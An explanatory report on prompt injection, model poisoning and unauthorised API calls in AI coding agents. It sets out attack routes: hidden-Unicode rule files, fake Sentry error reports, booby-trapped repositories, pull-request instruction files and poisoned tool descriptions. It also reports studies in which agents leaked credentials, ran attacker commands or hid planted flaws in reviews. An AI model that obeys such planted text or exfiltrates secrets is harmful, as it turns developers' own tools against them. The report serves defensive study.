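# Prompt injection, model poisoning and unauthorised API calls in AI coding tools

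## What can AI coding tools reach, and what are the three threats?

A coding assistant is a tool that uses a language model to suggest, write or change code. The earliest ones finished a line a programmer had begun. Current ones read whole projects, run programs, search the web and send requests to online services, often with the access rights of the developer who started them. This access creates three security threats. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in text that the assistant later reads. In model poisoning, an attacker tampers with the model or the examples it learns from. An unauthorised API call is a request the assistant makes to a service that its credentials allow but that the person responsible did not intend or approve.

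Most professional programmers now work with these tools. *AI Coding Agents* (JetBrains, 2026) surveyed more than 15,000 developers and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% daily. A coding agent is an assistant that also plans steps, runs commands and calls services with little or no approval of each step. JetBrains sells such tools, and it reweighted the answers partly to correct for respondents' familiarity with its products, so the percentages are approximate. Anthropic's Claude Code was the most used, at 39% of developers, and 21% used GitHub Copilot. Most of the examples below involve these two tools.

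### Four kinds of tool, in order of reach

Code completion tools have the least access. As the developer types, the tool sends a model the code around the cursor, plus snippets from other files open in the editor, and suggests the model's continuation. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions, a suggestion enters the file only when the developer accepts it. The tool runs no commands and uses the developer's login only to connect to the model.

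Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a review of 78 studies, date this generation to 2020–2022 and list only two ways to attack it: poisoned training data and manipulated output. That list is slightly incomplete, because GitHub advises developers to steer suggestions by writing comments in the code, and someone else may have written the comments in an open file. Having to accept each suggestion keeps the damage small, provided the developer reads what she accepts.

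With chat, the tool reads more. The developer asks a question in ordinary words, and the system adds material to it before sending it to the model. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat lists the name of the repository (the store that holds a project's code and its history), the open files, the earlier conversation and, where an administrator has allowed it, web search results. Some editors also add an instruction file, a project file that sets out how the assistant should behave. The output is still text, such as an explanation, a block of code or a command to try. In Windows Terminal, for instance, the developer must click to insert a suggested command and then run it herself. Strangers' text can now reach the model from the web, but a person still carries out every action under her own account.

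Agents that run commands remove that last limit. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent started in a project folder can use the project's files, its version history and the terminal, meaning "any command you could run". The agent therefore has the developer's own credentials, so if her machine holds a login for the company's cloud account, a command the agent runs can use it. Developers can extend the agent's reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server, a program that offers such a connection, can supply read-only data, instruction templates and functions for the model to call.

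How much of this a person sees depends on a setting. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the developer. GitHub's command-line agent asks for permission by default and stays inside the folder where it started. But GitHub's *Application card* for its agents describes an autopilot mode, for which users typically grant full permissions in advance.

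The fourth kind runs without a user present, inside a CI/CD pipeline. This is an automated system that tests, builds and publishes software when code changes or when someone opens an issue (a bug report or request on the project's page). Projects now use coding agents in these pipelines to sort issues, repair failing tests and review pull requests (proposed changes to the code). *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub in September 2026 for workflow files, which configure these pipelines. About 30,300 referred to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action.

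An agent running in a project's pipeline reads text that anyone on the internet can write, such as pull request descriptions, issues, comments in third-party code and web pages it fetches. It acts with the project's credentials, since no individual is logged in. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* requests permission to read and write the project's code, issues and pull requests, and the usual setup stores a key for the model provider as a repository secret. With these rights, the agent can change code, post public comments and run commands on the pipeline's machine.

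The count of workflow files measures adoption, not the number of exposed projects. Isbarov and colleagues study setups in which a stranger's contribution starts the agent without prior approval. By default, Anthropic's action rejects a run on an issue or pull request unless the person who triggered it has write access to the repository. The search doesn't show how many of the 30,300 files relax that rule. The rule also gives only partial protection, because a trusted maintainer can start the agent on an issue that a stranger wrote.

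Some agents that work alone have limited rights. GitHub's cloud agent works in a temporary environment, on one repository, and can push changes to only one branch, a working copy separate from the main code. A firewall restricts its outgoing connections by default, and the agent receives only secrets that someone has specifically added for it. It has less access to misuse than an agent with full permissions on a developer's laptop, although the developer is there to watch the laptop agent.

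### The path of a request

Suppose a developer starts a coding agent in her project and types "fix this bug".

The first threat on the path arises before the developer makes her request. The model learned to write code from a large body of public text and code, and anyone can publish code. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples where a model developer will collect them for training. Model poisoning means altering a model directly, for example by training it further, before others use it, though people also use the term loosely for both kinds of tampering. Either can leave a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. A model may have a backdoor even if the developer's request and project contain nothing harmful.

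Next the tool assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one time, whoever wrote it. Her three words are a tiny part of it. In Claude Code, the context holds the conversation so far, file contents, command output, the instruction file, notes the agent saved in earlier sessions, and standing instructions from the tool's maker. For Copilot, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* also lists the file's name and type, neighbouring tabs and the project's layout. It describes a filter that runs before the prompt reaches the model and blocks attempts to manipulate the system.

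Prompt injection is possible because the developer's request and a sentence in a stranger's bug report reach the model in the same stream. As the programmer and writer Simon Willison puts it, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the short pieces of text that a model processes. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison adds that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Labels can mark the source of each piece of text, but whether the model gives them their proper weight depends on its training, and no hard barrier enforces the distinction.

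The model then produces text. Some of it is for the developer to read, and some of it is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its input, such as "run the test suite". The model relies on the program around it, which Anthropic calls the agentic harness, to execute tool calls. The harness applies any permission check the settings require and then runs the command.

The result goes back into the context, and the model produces its next step from the whole context. Anthropic says that to fix failing tests, an agent typically runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. A single request can set off dozens of actions. Because the context keeps growing until the job is done, a task that began with clean material can take in hostile text later, when the agent opens a web page or prints a file that somebody else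 supplied.

Unauthorised calls happen when the tool acts. Running the tests affects only the developer's machine, but other tool calls reach outside it to fetch a package, query a database or publish a change. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo a mistaken edit with a few keystrokes. Anthropic warns that no such copy exists for actions on remote systems, such as databases, APIs and deployments. The effects of a mistaken request to a live service may therefore be permanent.

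### What the terms mean

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. It is direct when the attacker uses the model's main input channel, for example by typing something that overrides the operator's rules. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in material the model was only supposed to process. The indirect form matters more for coding assistants, because the person typing is usually the victim. The distinction is less clear for agents in pipelines, because some workflows copy the text of a pull request straight into the prompt, which puts a stranger's words where the user's request would normally go.

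Willison, who named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user coaxes a model into output that its maker forbids. He complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor. That is mostly true of jailbreaking, but an attacker can use prompt injection to turn a user's own tool against them.

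Injection and poisoning also differ in how long they last and whom they reach. Injected text works while it remains in the context, or longer if it gets into an instruction file or the agent's saved notes. Poisoning is part of the model itself, so it reaches everyone who uses that model, in every project, until someone replaces the model.

An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Programs usually use a token to prove that they are allowed to make a request. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, defines an access token as a credential that represents specific access attributes, such as lifetime and scope, which is the set of requests the token permits and what they can act on. In its pipelines, GitHub creates a new token at the start of each job, limits it to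 the repository that contains the workflow, and lets it expire when the job finishes or reaches a time limit. Separate read and write permissions cover code, issues, pull requests and other parts of the repository. GitHub's framework for agents in pipelines gives them read-only access by default and leaves any writing to a separate job.

A token's scope determines what a program can do with it, regardless of why the program does it. If a token permits its holder to delete records, the service will delete them whether or not the developer wanted that. Engineers often use "unauthorised" for a request that a service refuses because the credentials are missing or wrong. Here, an unauthorised API call is one that the service accepts but the person responsible has not approved.

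### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. He argues that an agent with all three is easy to trick into fetching the private data and sending it to an attacker.

The agent that is fixing the bug has all of these by default or nearly so. Its private data is the source code and any keys on the machine. The untrusted content may be the bug report itself. Almost any web request can send data out, since even the address of an image can carry stolen text. One connection can provide all of these capabilities. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and open pull requests that expose what it found there. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases he collected,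 usually by blocking the route that let data out. They cannot do this for combinations that users assemble themselves from separate tools, and Willison advises those users to avoid the combination altogether.

The trifecta lets an attacker steal private data, but an injected instruction can do other kinds of harm without private data or an outgoing channel of the attacker's choosing. Isbarov and colleagues list two: the agent approves a malicious pull request, or it writes a backdoor into software that the project's users will install. Their claim that the trifecta is the precondition for prompt injection attacks is therefore too strong, and it goes further than Willison's. Removing one part of the trifecta makes an agent much safer against leaks, but may not make it any safer against sabotage.

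### Two causes and an outcome

Of the three threats, model poisoning and prompt injection are methods of attack, and an unauthorised API call is an outcome that either can produce. Such a call can also happen without an attacker.

Suppose the agent deletes records from the live customer database while fixing the bug. The model may have a backdoor that produced the call when it encountered its trigger, or it may have followed an instruction in the bug report. It may also have confused the live database with a similarly named test database, and the credentials on the developer's machine worked for both. Anthropic's documentation, which Willison quotes, warns that letting the agent run arbitrary commands can lead to data loss, system corruption or data theft, and it mentions prompt injection only as an example of how the theft might happen.

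Prompt injection and model poisoning can also cause harm without an unauthorised API call. For example, a poisoned completion tool might suggest a weak encryption routine, and the harm begins when the developer accepts the suggestion and ships the code.

This affects which evidence and remedies are relevant to each threat. A test of how often injected instructions succeed doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes without them. Replacing a poisoned model doesn't reduce the permissions of an over-powerful token. Narrowing those permissions limits the loss in all three versions of the database story, though it doesn't fix the weak encryption. The service's own log will be little help to someone investigating the deletion, because it may show a valid token and a permitted request in every version.

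## How does prompt injection reach a coding assistant?

To use prompt injection against a developer, an attacker has to put text where the developer's assistant will read it. Software projects have many such places, and some accept text from anyone with a free account. The attack works because models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material they should only process.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

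Before a tool sends the context to a model, it adds role tags that label each stretch of text by its source. The usual roles are the system (the tool's maker), the user, the model's answers, its private reasoning, and the output of tools. Developers train their models to give each role a different level of authority. The maker's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as instructions.

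*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that a model processes every token in its context, whatever its tag, through the same attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to the others. During training, the model learns to recognise instructions by their position, formatting and statistical patterns in the text, and an attacker can imitate at least some of these.

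Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags matter inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and found that the style of the passages outweighed their tags. With the correct tags, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning. That figure was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's text. In the last case, the probe gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text.

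This helps attackers, who don't control the tool's tags but do control the style of any web page they write. Ye and colleagues argue that such "role confusion" is the mechanism behind prompt injection in general. Their best evidence comes from attacks that imitated a model's reasoning. When they rewrote the imitations to keep the argument but lose the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Plain injected commands mostly failed against the same models, and the evidence for them is a correlation. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded more often where the probe measured more confusion. Style is clearly one of the cues that models rely on, but it is less certain that it explains most successful injections.

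*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same space with no enforced separation between them. The proof doesn't show how often attacks will succeed, and it doesn't rule out perfect prevention in a model that enforces the separation. The paper compares these models to ordinary computers, which also keep programs and data in shared memory. Engineers made computers safer by combining changes to the hardware, the software that runs programs and the programming languages, since each change alone stopped only some attacks. The method in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* attempts something similar by training a model to carry out an instruction only when an explicit call names both the instruction and the data it applies to.

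Most tools still depend on delimiters, role labels and written warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful but not as a firm boundary.

Prompt injection is hard to prevent in coding tools, even in theory, because much of a project's data consists of legitimate instructions. The README file that introduces a project explains how to install it, and an error message may name the command that fixes the error. An agent that ignored all such text would be little use, so the tool needs some way to decide which instructions to follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this as an open research problem and adds that solving it would not be enough. Hostile data can do damage even when the agent follows no outside instructions, for example by supplying a false value that the agent then passes to a tool.

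### From a web page to a developer's terminal

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone else places instructions in text that an application retrieves for a model. They argued that processing retrieved text is comparable to running a stranger's code. On Microsoft's Bing Chat, instructions on a web page affected the model even when the user could not see them. Requests that the chat filter blocked when a user typed them got through when they came from a web page. In a mock application with long-term memory, an injected instruction survived a reset because the model had saved it and later read it back.

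They also tested code completion by placing instructions in a comment inside a software package. When a user opened the package in the editor, GitHub Copilot could include the comment in its context. The instructions stayed active until the tool dropped that snippet to make room for others. This worked in small examples, but the effect was very sensitive to the surrounding code and became much weaker in larger applications. The researchers could not see how Copilot chose its snippets and left open whether the attack was feasible in real projects. They also conceded that someone who gets a developer to import a package can already run code on her machine. The comment makes the attack stealthier, because automated tests do not detect it.

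Prompt injection is more dangerous in a coding agent, which can run commands as well as suggest code. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack on such an agent with four elements. The first is the user's instruction, such as a request to build a web app, and the second is the codebase she is working on. The third is an external resource she adds to the project, such as a shared rule file, a copied repository or an MCP server, in which the attacker has planted an instruction. The fourth is an unauthorised command, which the agent runs in her terminal while it completes her task. The attack fails if the agent ignores the planted instruction or refuses to run the command.

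The attacker in this definition has no direct access to the developer's machine and can influence the agent only through the text she imports. Liu and colleagues built a testing framework, AIShellJack, around this definition. They assume that the developer lets the agent run commands without asking her each time, which they describe as common practice. The definition suits their purpose because a program can check whether a command ran, but it is too narrow to cover prompt injection in general. An injected instruction can also do harm without any terminal command, by making an agent write insecure code or approve somebody else's.

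### Repository files and comments

Anyone can publish a repository, and anyone whose contribution a project accepts can add text to its files. The assistant must read these files to understand the project before changing it. Maloyan and Namiot write that attackers can leave instructions in source comments, README files and the manifest files that name a project's dependencies. A comment doesn't affect how a program runs, so a developer would notice a planted one only by reading the file. Few people read every comment in a package they have just downloaded, and many use an assistant to avoid doing so.

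Reviewing unfamiliar code can therefore be risky in itself. *Claude Code*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a high-severity flaw that could let untrusted code under review take control of Anthropic's agent. The agent could then, without asking for the developer's approval, run commands that sent API keys and other sensitive information from her machine to an outside server. Anthropic fixed the flaw in June 2025.

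An attacker may not need a suspicious comment. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, using a repository that looked entirely normal. It held set-up notes, a package that would not work until it was initialised, and a script that initialised it. When a developer asked Claude Code to get the project running, the agent installed the requirements and then ran the command suggested in the package's error message. The script then fetched and ran further commands from a record on the internet that the attacker controlled. These gave the attacker a remote session with the developer's privileges and access to the keys stored in her environment. Her terminal showed only two routine status lines.

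The final commands were never in the repository, but the script that fetched and ran them was, and a careful reviewer could have asked why a set-up step runs whatever an outside record contains. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore overstate the case when they say that no scanner or human reviewer would catch this. They are right that the agent judged only the first step. It treated the recommended command as a routine fix and did not check what it would set off. Requiring approval for each command would have helped less than one might expect, because the developer would have seen only the harmless-looking command from the project's own instructions.

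Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection, and it fits the wider concern that agents act on hostile data without recognising it as an instruction. The label is debatable, because a person who followed the same notes by hand would have lost control of her machine in the same way. But the agent followed them immediately, whereas a person might have opened the script first. Hall and Engelbrecht report no response from Anthropic. They advise makers of agents to show the developer everything that a set-up command will run, including scripts it calls and anything those scripts download.

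### Issues and pull requests

An outsider can usually open an issue or a pull request on a public repository. The assistant reads the text when a developer asks it to fix the bug or review the change, or when a pipeline automatically passes it each new contribution. A maintainer may not see all of the same text. Isbarov and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used HTML comments, which web pages don't display. In an automated pipeline, the assistant may also finish before any maintainer looks.

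In one of their own tests, Isbarov and colleagues used a workflow for the coding agent Cline that anyone could start by mentioning the agent in a comment. An issue written to look like a routine diagnostic request led the agent to post a list of the owner's private repositories where anyone reading the issue could see it. The agent was running on gpt-4o-mini, which is now an old and weak model, and they found that more capable models mostly refused instructions that arrived this way.

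A pull request can also carry text to an agent indirectly. In a workflow that asks Claude to repair failing tests, the agent receives the log of each failure, so a contributor can put instructions in a test's failure message. When Isbarov and colleagues tried this from the repository owner's account, the agent followed the instructions in all five runs and moved a release label to code that nobody had reviewed. When they tried it from an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because it checks for information that GitHub does not fill in for contributions from outside copies of the project. An unrelated platform rule, rather than the model, blocked the attack. Testing the model alone therefore makes it hard to judge whether an attacker's text would reach it through the surrounding system.

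### Tool descriptions and tool results

Each tool a coding agent uses comes with a description, written by the tool's publisher, that goes into the context so the agent knows what the tool does. An attacker can publish a tool with malicious instructions in its description. This is harder than posting an issue, because she has to publish the tool and persuade developers to install it. Maloyan and Namiot cite a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which the description of a data-fetching tool included what looked like ordinary documentation but was an instruction to first read a file of login credentials and pass on its contents.

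A developer could spot such a sentence if she read the description before installing the tool. But the publisher may change the tool after she has approved it, a trick known as a "rug pull". She also can't assume that somebody else has checked the tool. In their comparison of four platforms for extensions and tools, Maloyan and Namiot list a marketplace review for GitHub Copilot but no review for Claude Code, Cursor or OpenAI's Codex.

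The results that a tool returns are a separate problem, because they can contain other people's text even if the tool's publisher is honest. For example, a tool that reads email or a project's issues returns whatever people have written there. Maloyan and Namiot say that agents should treat tool responses as untrusted data. However, an agent often cannot identify who wrote a particular line, and the developer may never look at the raw response.

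### Error reports and web pages

Strangers can often write error reports, even though these look like the private output of a developer's own software. Sentry, a widely used service, collects errors from running applications, including the code that runs in visitors' browsers. The application sends reports with a key that is visible in the website's code. Sentry designed it that way, and the key only permits sending, so anyone who reads the code can send a report too.

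Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack the company calls "agentjacking". The attacker sends Sentry a false error report containing a supposed resolution, formatted like Sentry's own guidance. When a developer later asks her agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent retrieves the report through Sentry's MCP server, mistakes the resolution for Sentry's advice and runs the attacker's software with the developer's privileges. The attacker can then access environment variables, cloud keys and the addresses of private repositories. Muncaster's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore untrusted data.

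Tenet Security says that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in controlled testing, and that it found 2,388 exposed organisations. Muncaster explains that these organisations have a valid key that an attacker could use to send reports. Sentry intends the keys to be public, so the figure is partly a count of Sentry's customers. An organisation is at risk only if its developers also let an agent read the reports and run commands. Tenet sells security for AI agents, and its conclusion that the attack can be caught only while the agent is running favours that kind of product.

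Sentry's response shows how hard it is to assign responsibility for this route. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged it but left the underlying design unchanged, calling the issue "technically not defensible". It instead added a filter that blocks one specific string, which will not stop an attacker who changes the wording. Sentry still has a point, because a service that collects errors from people's browsers has to accept reports from the public. It could label the text as untrusted before passing it to an agent, but models do not reliably follow such labels.

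A developer who opened the report herself might have wondered why an error was recommending an unfamiliar package, but she delegated the task so that she wouldn't have to open it. Web pages pose the same risk, because anyone can publish one and agents read them when they look up documentation or search for the cause of an error. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that attackers could use search engine optimisation to push a hostile page up the results. A developer may not know which pages her agent read, and text that is invisible in a browser can still reach the model. People can also deliver the injection themselves by pasting a snippet from a website into the chat without noticing that it contains extra instructions.

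### Instruction files

The tool loads instruction files into the context automatically, without a search or request. They specify which libraries to use, how to name things and how the project is organised. The project's maintainers normally write them, but developers also copy them from strangers. Liu and colleagues took their test files from a public collection that had more than 33,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

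Prompt injection can reach a coding assistant through a copied rule file. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, calls this attack the "Rules File Backdoor". Karliner works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. The researchers wrote a rule file that looked like harmless advice on web pages and added instructions in Unicode characters that don't appear on the screen. When they asked Cursor, an AI code editor, for a simple web page, it produced one that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled, and its reply to the developer did not mention the script. The researchers demonstrated the same attack on GitHub Copilot. A rule file like this affects every later session of everyone on the team, and it often survives when somebody copies the project.

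Neither Cursor nor GitHub accepted it as a vulnerability in its product. Pillar informed Cursor on 26 February 2025, and in March Cursor twice replied that the risk was the user's responsibility. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, GitHub began showing a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text.

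The vendors' position is partly fair. A developer who checked the finished page could have seen the added script and removed it, but she could not have found the cause by reading the rule file. The hidden characters were also invisible when Karliner's team viewed them in GitHub's review screen for pull requests, so until May GitHub was asking users to review something that its website did not show them. The warning now alerts users to hidden characters on github.com, but it does nothing about instructions in ordinary letters. Liu and colleagues did not conceal the instructions in their test files. They reason that developers may not check long and complex files line by line, so an attacker can succeed with plain words.

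### User input and operator guidance

The Rules File Backdoor requires someone to adopt the attacker's file, but in a pipeline an attacker may be able to skip that step. When an agent reviews a pull request, the pipeline first copies the proposed version of the project to the machine where the agent will run. If the pull request adds an instruction file, the tool loads it before the review begins. A stranger can therefore give the agent instructions on how to review their contribution before anyone has approved it. Isbarov and colleagues found this in pipelines that needed no approval to run.

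Text can reach the model at different levels of trust. A pull request description arrives as user input, at the same level as an ordinary request. An instruction file arrives as guidance from the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent. For example, Anthropic's GitHub action instructs the model to "always read and follow" the project's CLAUDE.md file.

Isbarov and colleagues tested whether the level matters by delivering the same instruction by both routes, with the same model and workflow. They tried two attacks on each of nine models, one to steal a credential and one to distort a code review. Seven models followed the instruction file in both attacks. In ten of the fourteen comparisons on those seven, the same instruction failed in the pull request text, and in the other four it worked by either route. The wording did not change, so the difference must come from how the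 tool presented the instruction.

The code review attack used only a modest instruction. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret tokens. Without an instruction file, Claude reported the flaw. With a file stating that a separate team reviews such comparisons, Claude did not mention the flaw and commented only on matters unrelated to security. A real project might well have such a rule, and nothing in the sentence marks it as an attack.

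This is why malicious instruction files are harder for a model to resist. The model has some evidence of where a pull request's text came from and can refuse an odd request from a contributor, but the tool presents an instruction file as trusted. Isbarov and colleagues point out that once the file is loaded, the model cannot tell a stranger's version from the owner's. Ye and colleagues' findings suggest better role recognition as a remedy, but it would not help here, because the model would correctly identify the file's role as operator guidance even though an attacker wrote it.

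Developers also cannot simply train models to disregard these files, because the agent needs them to follow a project's real conventions. The tool could refuse to load instruction files from unapproved contributions, but the set of files to exclude keeps growing. During Isbarov and colleagues' study, it grew from plain text files to include custom commands and custom tools, which the researchers did not test as attack routes.

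The tool also has to keep the two levels apart. The researchers repeated the Claude attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The results on GitLab matched those on GitHub. On Hugging Face, the attempt to steal a credential through the text of the pull request succeeded in all five runs, although it had failed every time on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers suspect that the agent on Hugging Face gives user input the same authority as operator guidance, but they did not examine how it works to confirm this.

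Two of the newest models in the study, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both attacks through instruction files, so a model can sometimes refuse malicious instructions even when they arrive with the higher level of trust. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the study, complied with both. Isbarov and colleagues could not determine whether capability, training or the tools' own prompts explained the difference.

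## How often does prompt injection succeed?

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Published rates for coding tools range from 0% to more than 80%, and two tests of the same product in the same summer produced results near opposite ends of that range. Much of the difference comes from what the testers counted and how hard they tried to make the attacks work.

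### Coding tools that run commands without asking

The most widely quoted high success rate is 84%, from Liu and colleagues' tests with AIShellJack. They wrote 314 hostile instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' methods. Each instruction described a task, such as listing the machine's settings or creating a user account, in neutral technical language that did not reveal its purpose. They put one instruction at a time into a rule file, opened one of five public codebases in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, and asked the tool to refactor (reorganise) the code according to the rules. They gave the tool three minutes to respond and ran each test once.

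In Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses the model itself, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the hostile instructions succeeded, depending on the codebase. The researchers also compared editors and models on one TypeScript codebase. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the hostile instructions in 76.8% of attempts in Cursor but only 41.1% in Copilot, the lowest rate in the study. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 followed them in 69.1% of attempts in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. Gemini was easier to attack than Claude in Cursor but harder in Copilot, so a success rate measured for one combination of model and editor may not hold when either changes.

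Liu and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the tool ran a command that matched at least a fifth of the expected command's parts, or even one part that was not routine set-up. This rule might count commands that the agent would have run anyway, so the researchers checked 339 of their 2,826 results by hand. The automatic verdict was right in 99.1% of them, but only 89.6% of the successful attacks did everything the instruction asked for. If that share holds for the best case, the 84% success rate falls to about 75% when only complete successes count.

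The average also depends on the mix of instructions. In Cursor's automatic mode, 91.1% of the "discovery" instructions succeeded. These are instructions to find out what is on the machine, which might also be necessary in a legitimate project. Instructions to send data out succeeded least often, at 55.6%. More than a third of the 314 instructions concerned hiding from security tools or disabling them, and a real attacker would have no reason to use the same proportions.

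In a smaller test with 20 of the instructions, at least 15 attacks succeeded however the developer's request was worded. But when the researchers removed text that presented the hostile instruction as a legitimate requirement, successes fell to one or none in two of the variants. The high success rates therefore apply to carefully framed instructions.

All of these figures are now out of date, because the researchers tested Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot 1.102, which date from mid-2025. They also set both tools to run every command without the developer's approval. They argue that attacks can succeed without that setting, for example when the agent writes a harmful script that the developer later runs, but the 41–84% range does not measure such attacks.

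In a follow-up article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeat the range without adding new measurements. They argue that the problem is architectural, because attacks worked across editors, models and programming languages. They go too far in adding that the results did not depend on the codebase. The rates in Cursor differed by 17 percentage points between codebases, and attempts to gain higher privileges succeeded 33 times out of 38 on three codebases but only 17 times on another. More usefully, they describe an agent that was told to find cloud credentials. It began by scanning the whole disk, identified this as inefficient and narrowed the search to the user's home directory. An attacker who can rely on this kind of problem-solving does not need to know how the victim's machine is organised.

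### Live pipelines and simulated ones

Whether an attack succeeds in a CI/CD pipeline depends partly on the platform's own rules, so Isbarov and colleagues ran their attacks on GitHub itself. For each run, their framework, GitInject, created a new repository, triggered a real workflow with a hostile contribution, inspected the result and deleted the repository. They tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each scenario five times.

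In most scenarios, the researchers counted an attack as successful if it caused a change they could verify in GitHub's records, such as a credential in a public comment. An attack on the agent's judgement succeeded if the agent's review failed to mention a planted flaw. A model graded those reviews, and the researchers then read every verdict.

Every provider failed at least one high-severity scenario. Not every scenario applies to every workflow, so the results cover 23 pairings of scenario and workflow. Attacks succeeded in 15 of them. Attacks that distorted a code review worked in five of six pairings, and credential theft worked in five of ten. An attack that runs up the project's bill worked in all four pairings. The attacker needs no stolen secret and simply submits a very long pull request that keeps the agent busy. In one test this cost the owner $1.11, compared with $0.32 when the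 agent refused. The sums are small, but the attacker pays nothing and can submit another request.

The researchers chose which attacks to test, so these fractions don't estimate how often a random attack on a random project would work. They also tested only pipelines that a stranger can start without approval. For Google's workflow, they changed the trigger so that pull requests from outsiders could reach the project's secrets, and they describe this trigger as the natural choice for a project that wants fully automatic reviews. They told the providers about every confirmed vulnerability, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

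On GitHub, all five runs of each scenario had the same outcome, which is unusual for language models. To test whether this was because the attacks depended on exact wording, the researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of two attacks and tried them on one workflow. Like the originals, all the paraphrases worked in an instruction file and none worked in the text of a pull request.

Five runs are still very few. The researchers calculated that an attack which failed in all five could have a true success rate as high as 43.4% per run, and one which succeeded in all five could have a rate as low as 56.6%. They therefore do not treat their failed attacks as evidence that the risk is near zero.

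Live tests are slow and cost money, so most benchmarks simulate the agent's environment. When the model issues a command, the test program returns made-up output. Isbarov and colleagues measured what simulation misses by rebuilding ten attack tasks in three simulated benchmarks. The best known of these, AgentDojo, has 629 security tests set in four imitation applications. The researchers then compared the simulated verdicts with live results on 69 channels. A channel is one attack task tried on one model while it does one job.

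On GitHub, 14 of the 69 attacks succeeded. AgentDojo's simulation classified ten of those 14 (71.4%) as safe and predicted success for eight of the 55 that failed on GitHub. The other two benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, missed all 14 successful attacks.

Both kinds of error arose because the simulated machine differed from the real one. On the real machine, GitHub's own software had stored a credential before the agent started. The simulated machine had no such credential, so a model that obeyed the hostile instruction found nothing to steal, and the simulation recorded a failed attack. The simulation also allowed some outgoing connections that the real machine blocked, which made certain attacks look more dangerous than they were.

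InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted failure every time, so they missed every attack that succeeded. An overall accuracy score would have hidden this. Because most of the attacks did fail, the two agreed with GitHub on 79.7% of channels, more than AgentDojo's 73.9%.

The 71.4% rests on 14 attacks, and the researchers put the plausible range at 45% to 88%. They also chose the tasks to measure this gap, and six of the ten depended on things that exist only on a real pipeline machine, so the figure is not AgentDojo's general miss rate. They acknowledge that the three benchmarks were not designed for pipelines. Still, a low score in a simulation without a pipeline is little reassurance to a team that deploys an agent in one.

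### What the "over 85%" figure measures

Maloyan and Namiot write in their January 2026 review that attack success rates against state-of-the-art defences exceed 85% when the attacker is adaptive, meaning that she adjusts the attack to the defence. Although the review covers 78 studies, they took their rates mainly from three sources and did not repeat any of the experiments.

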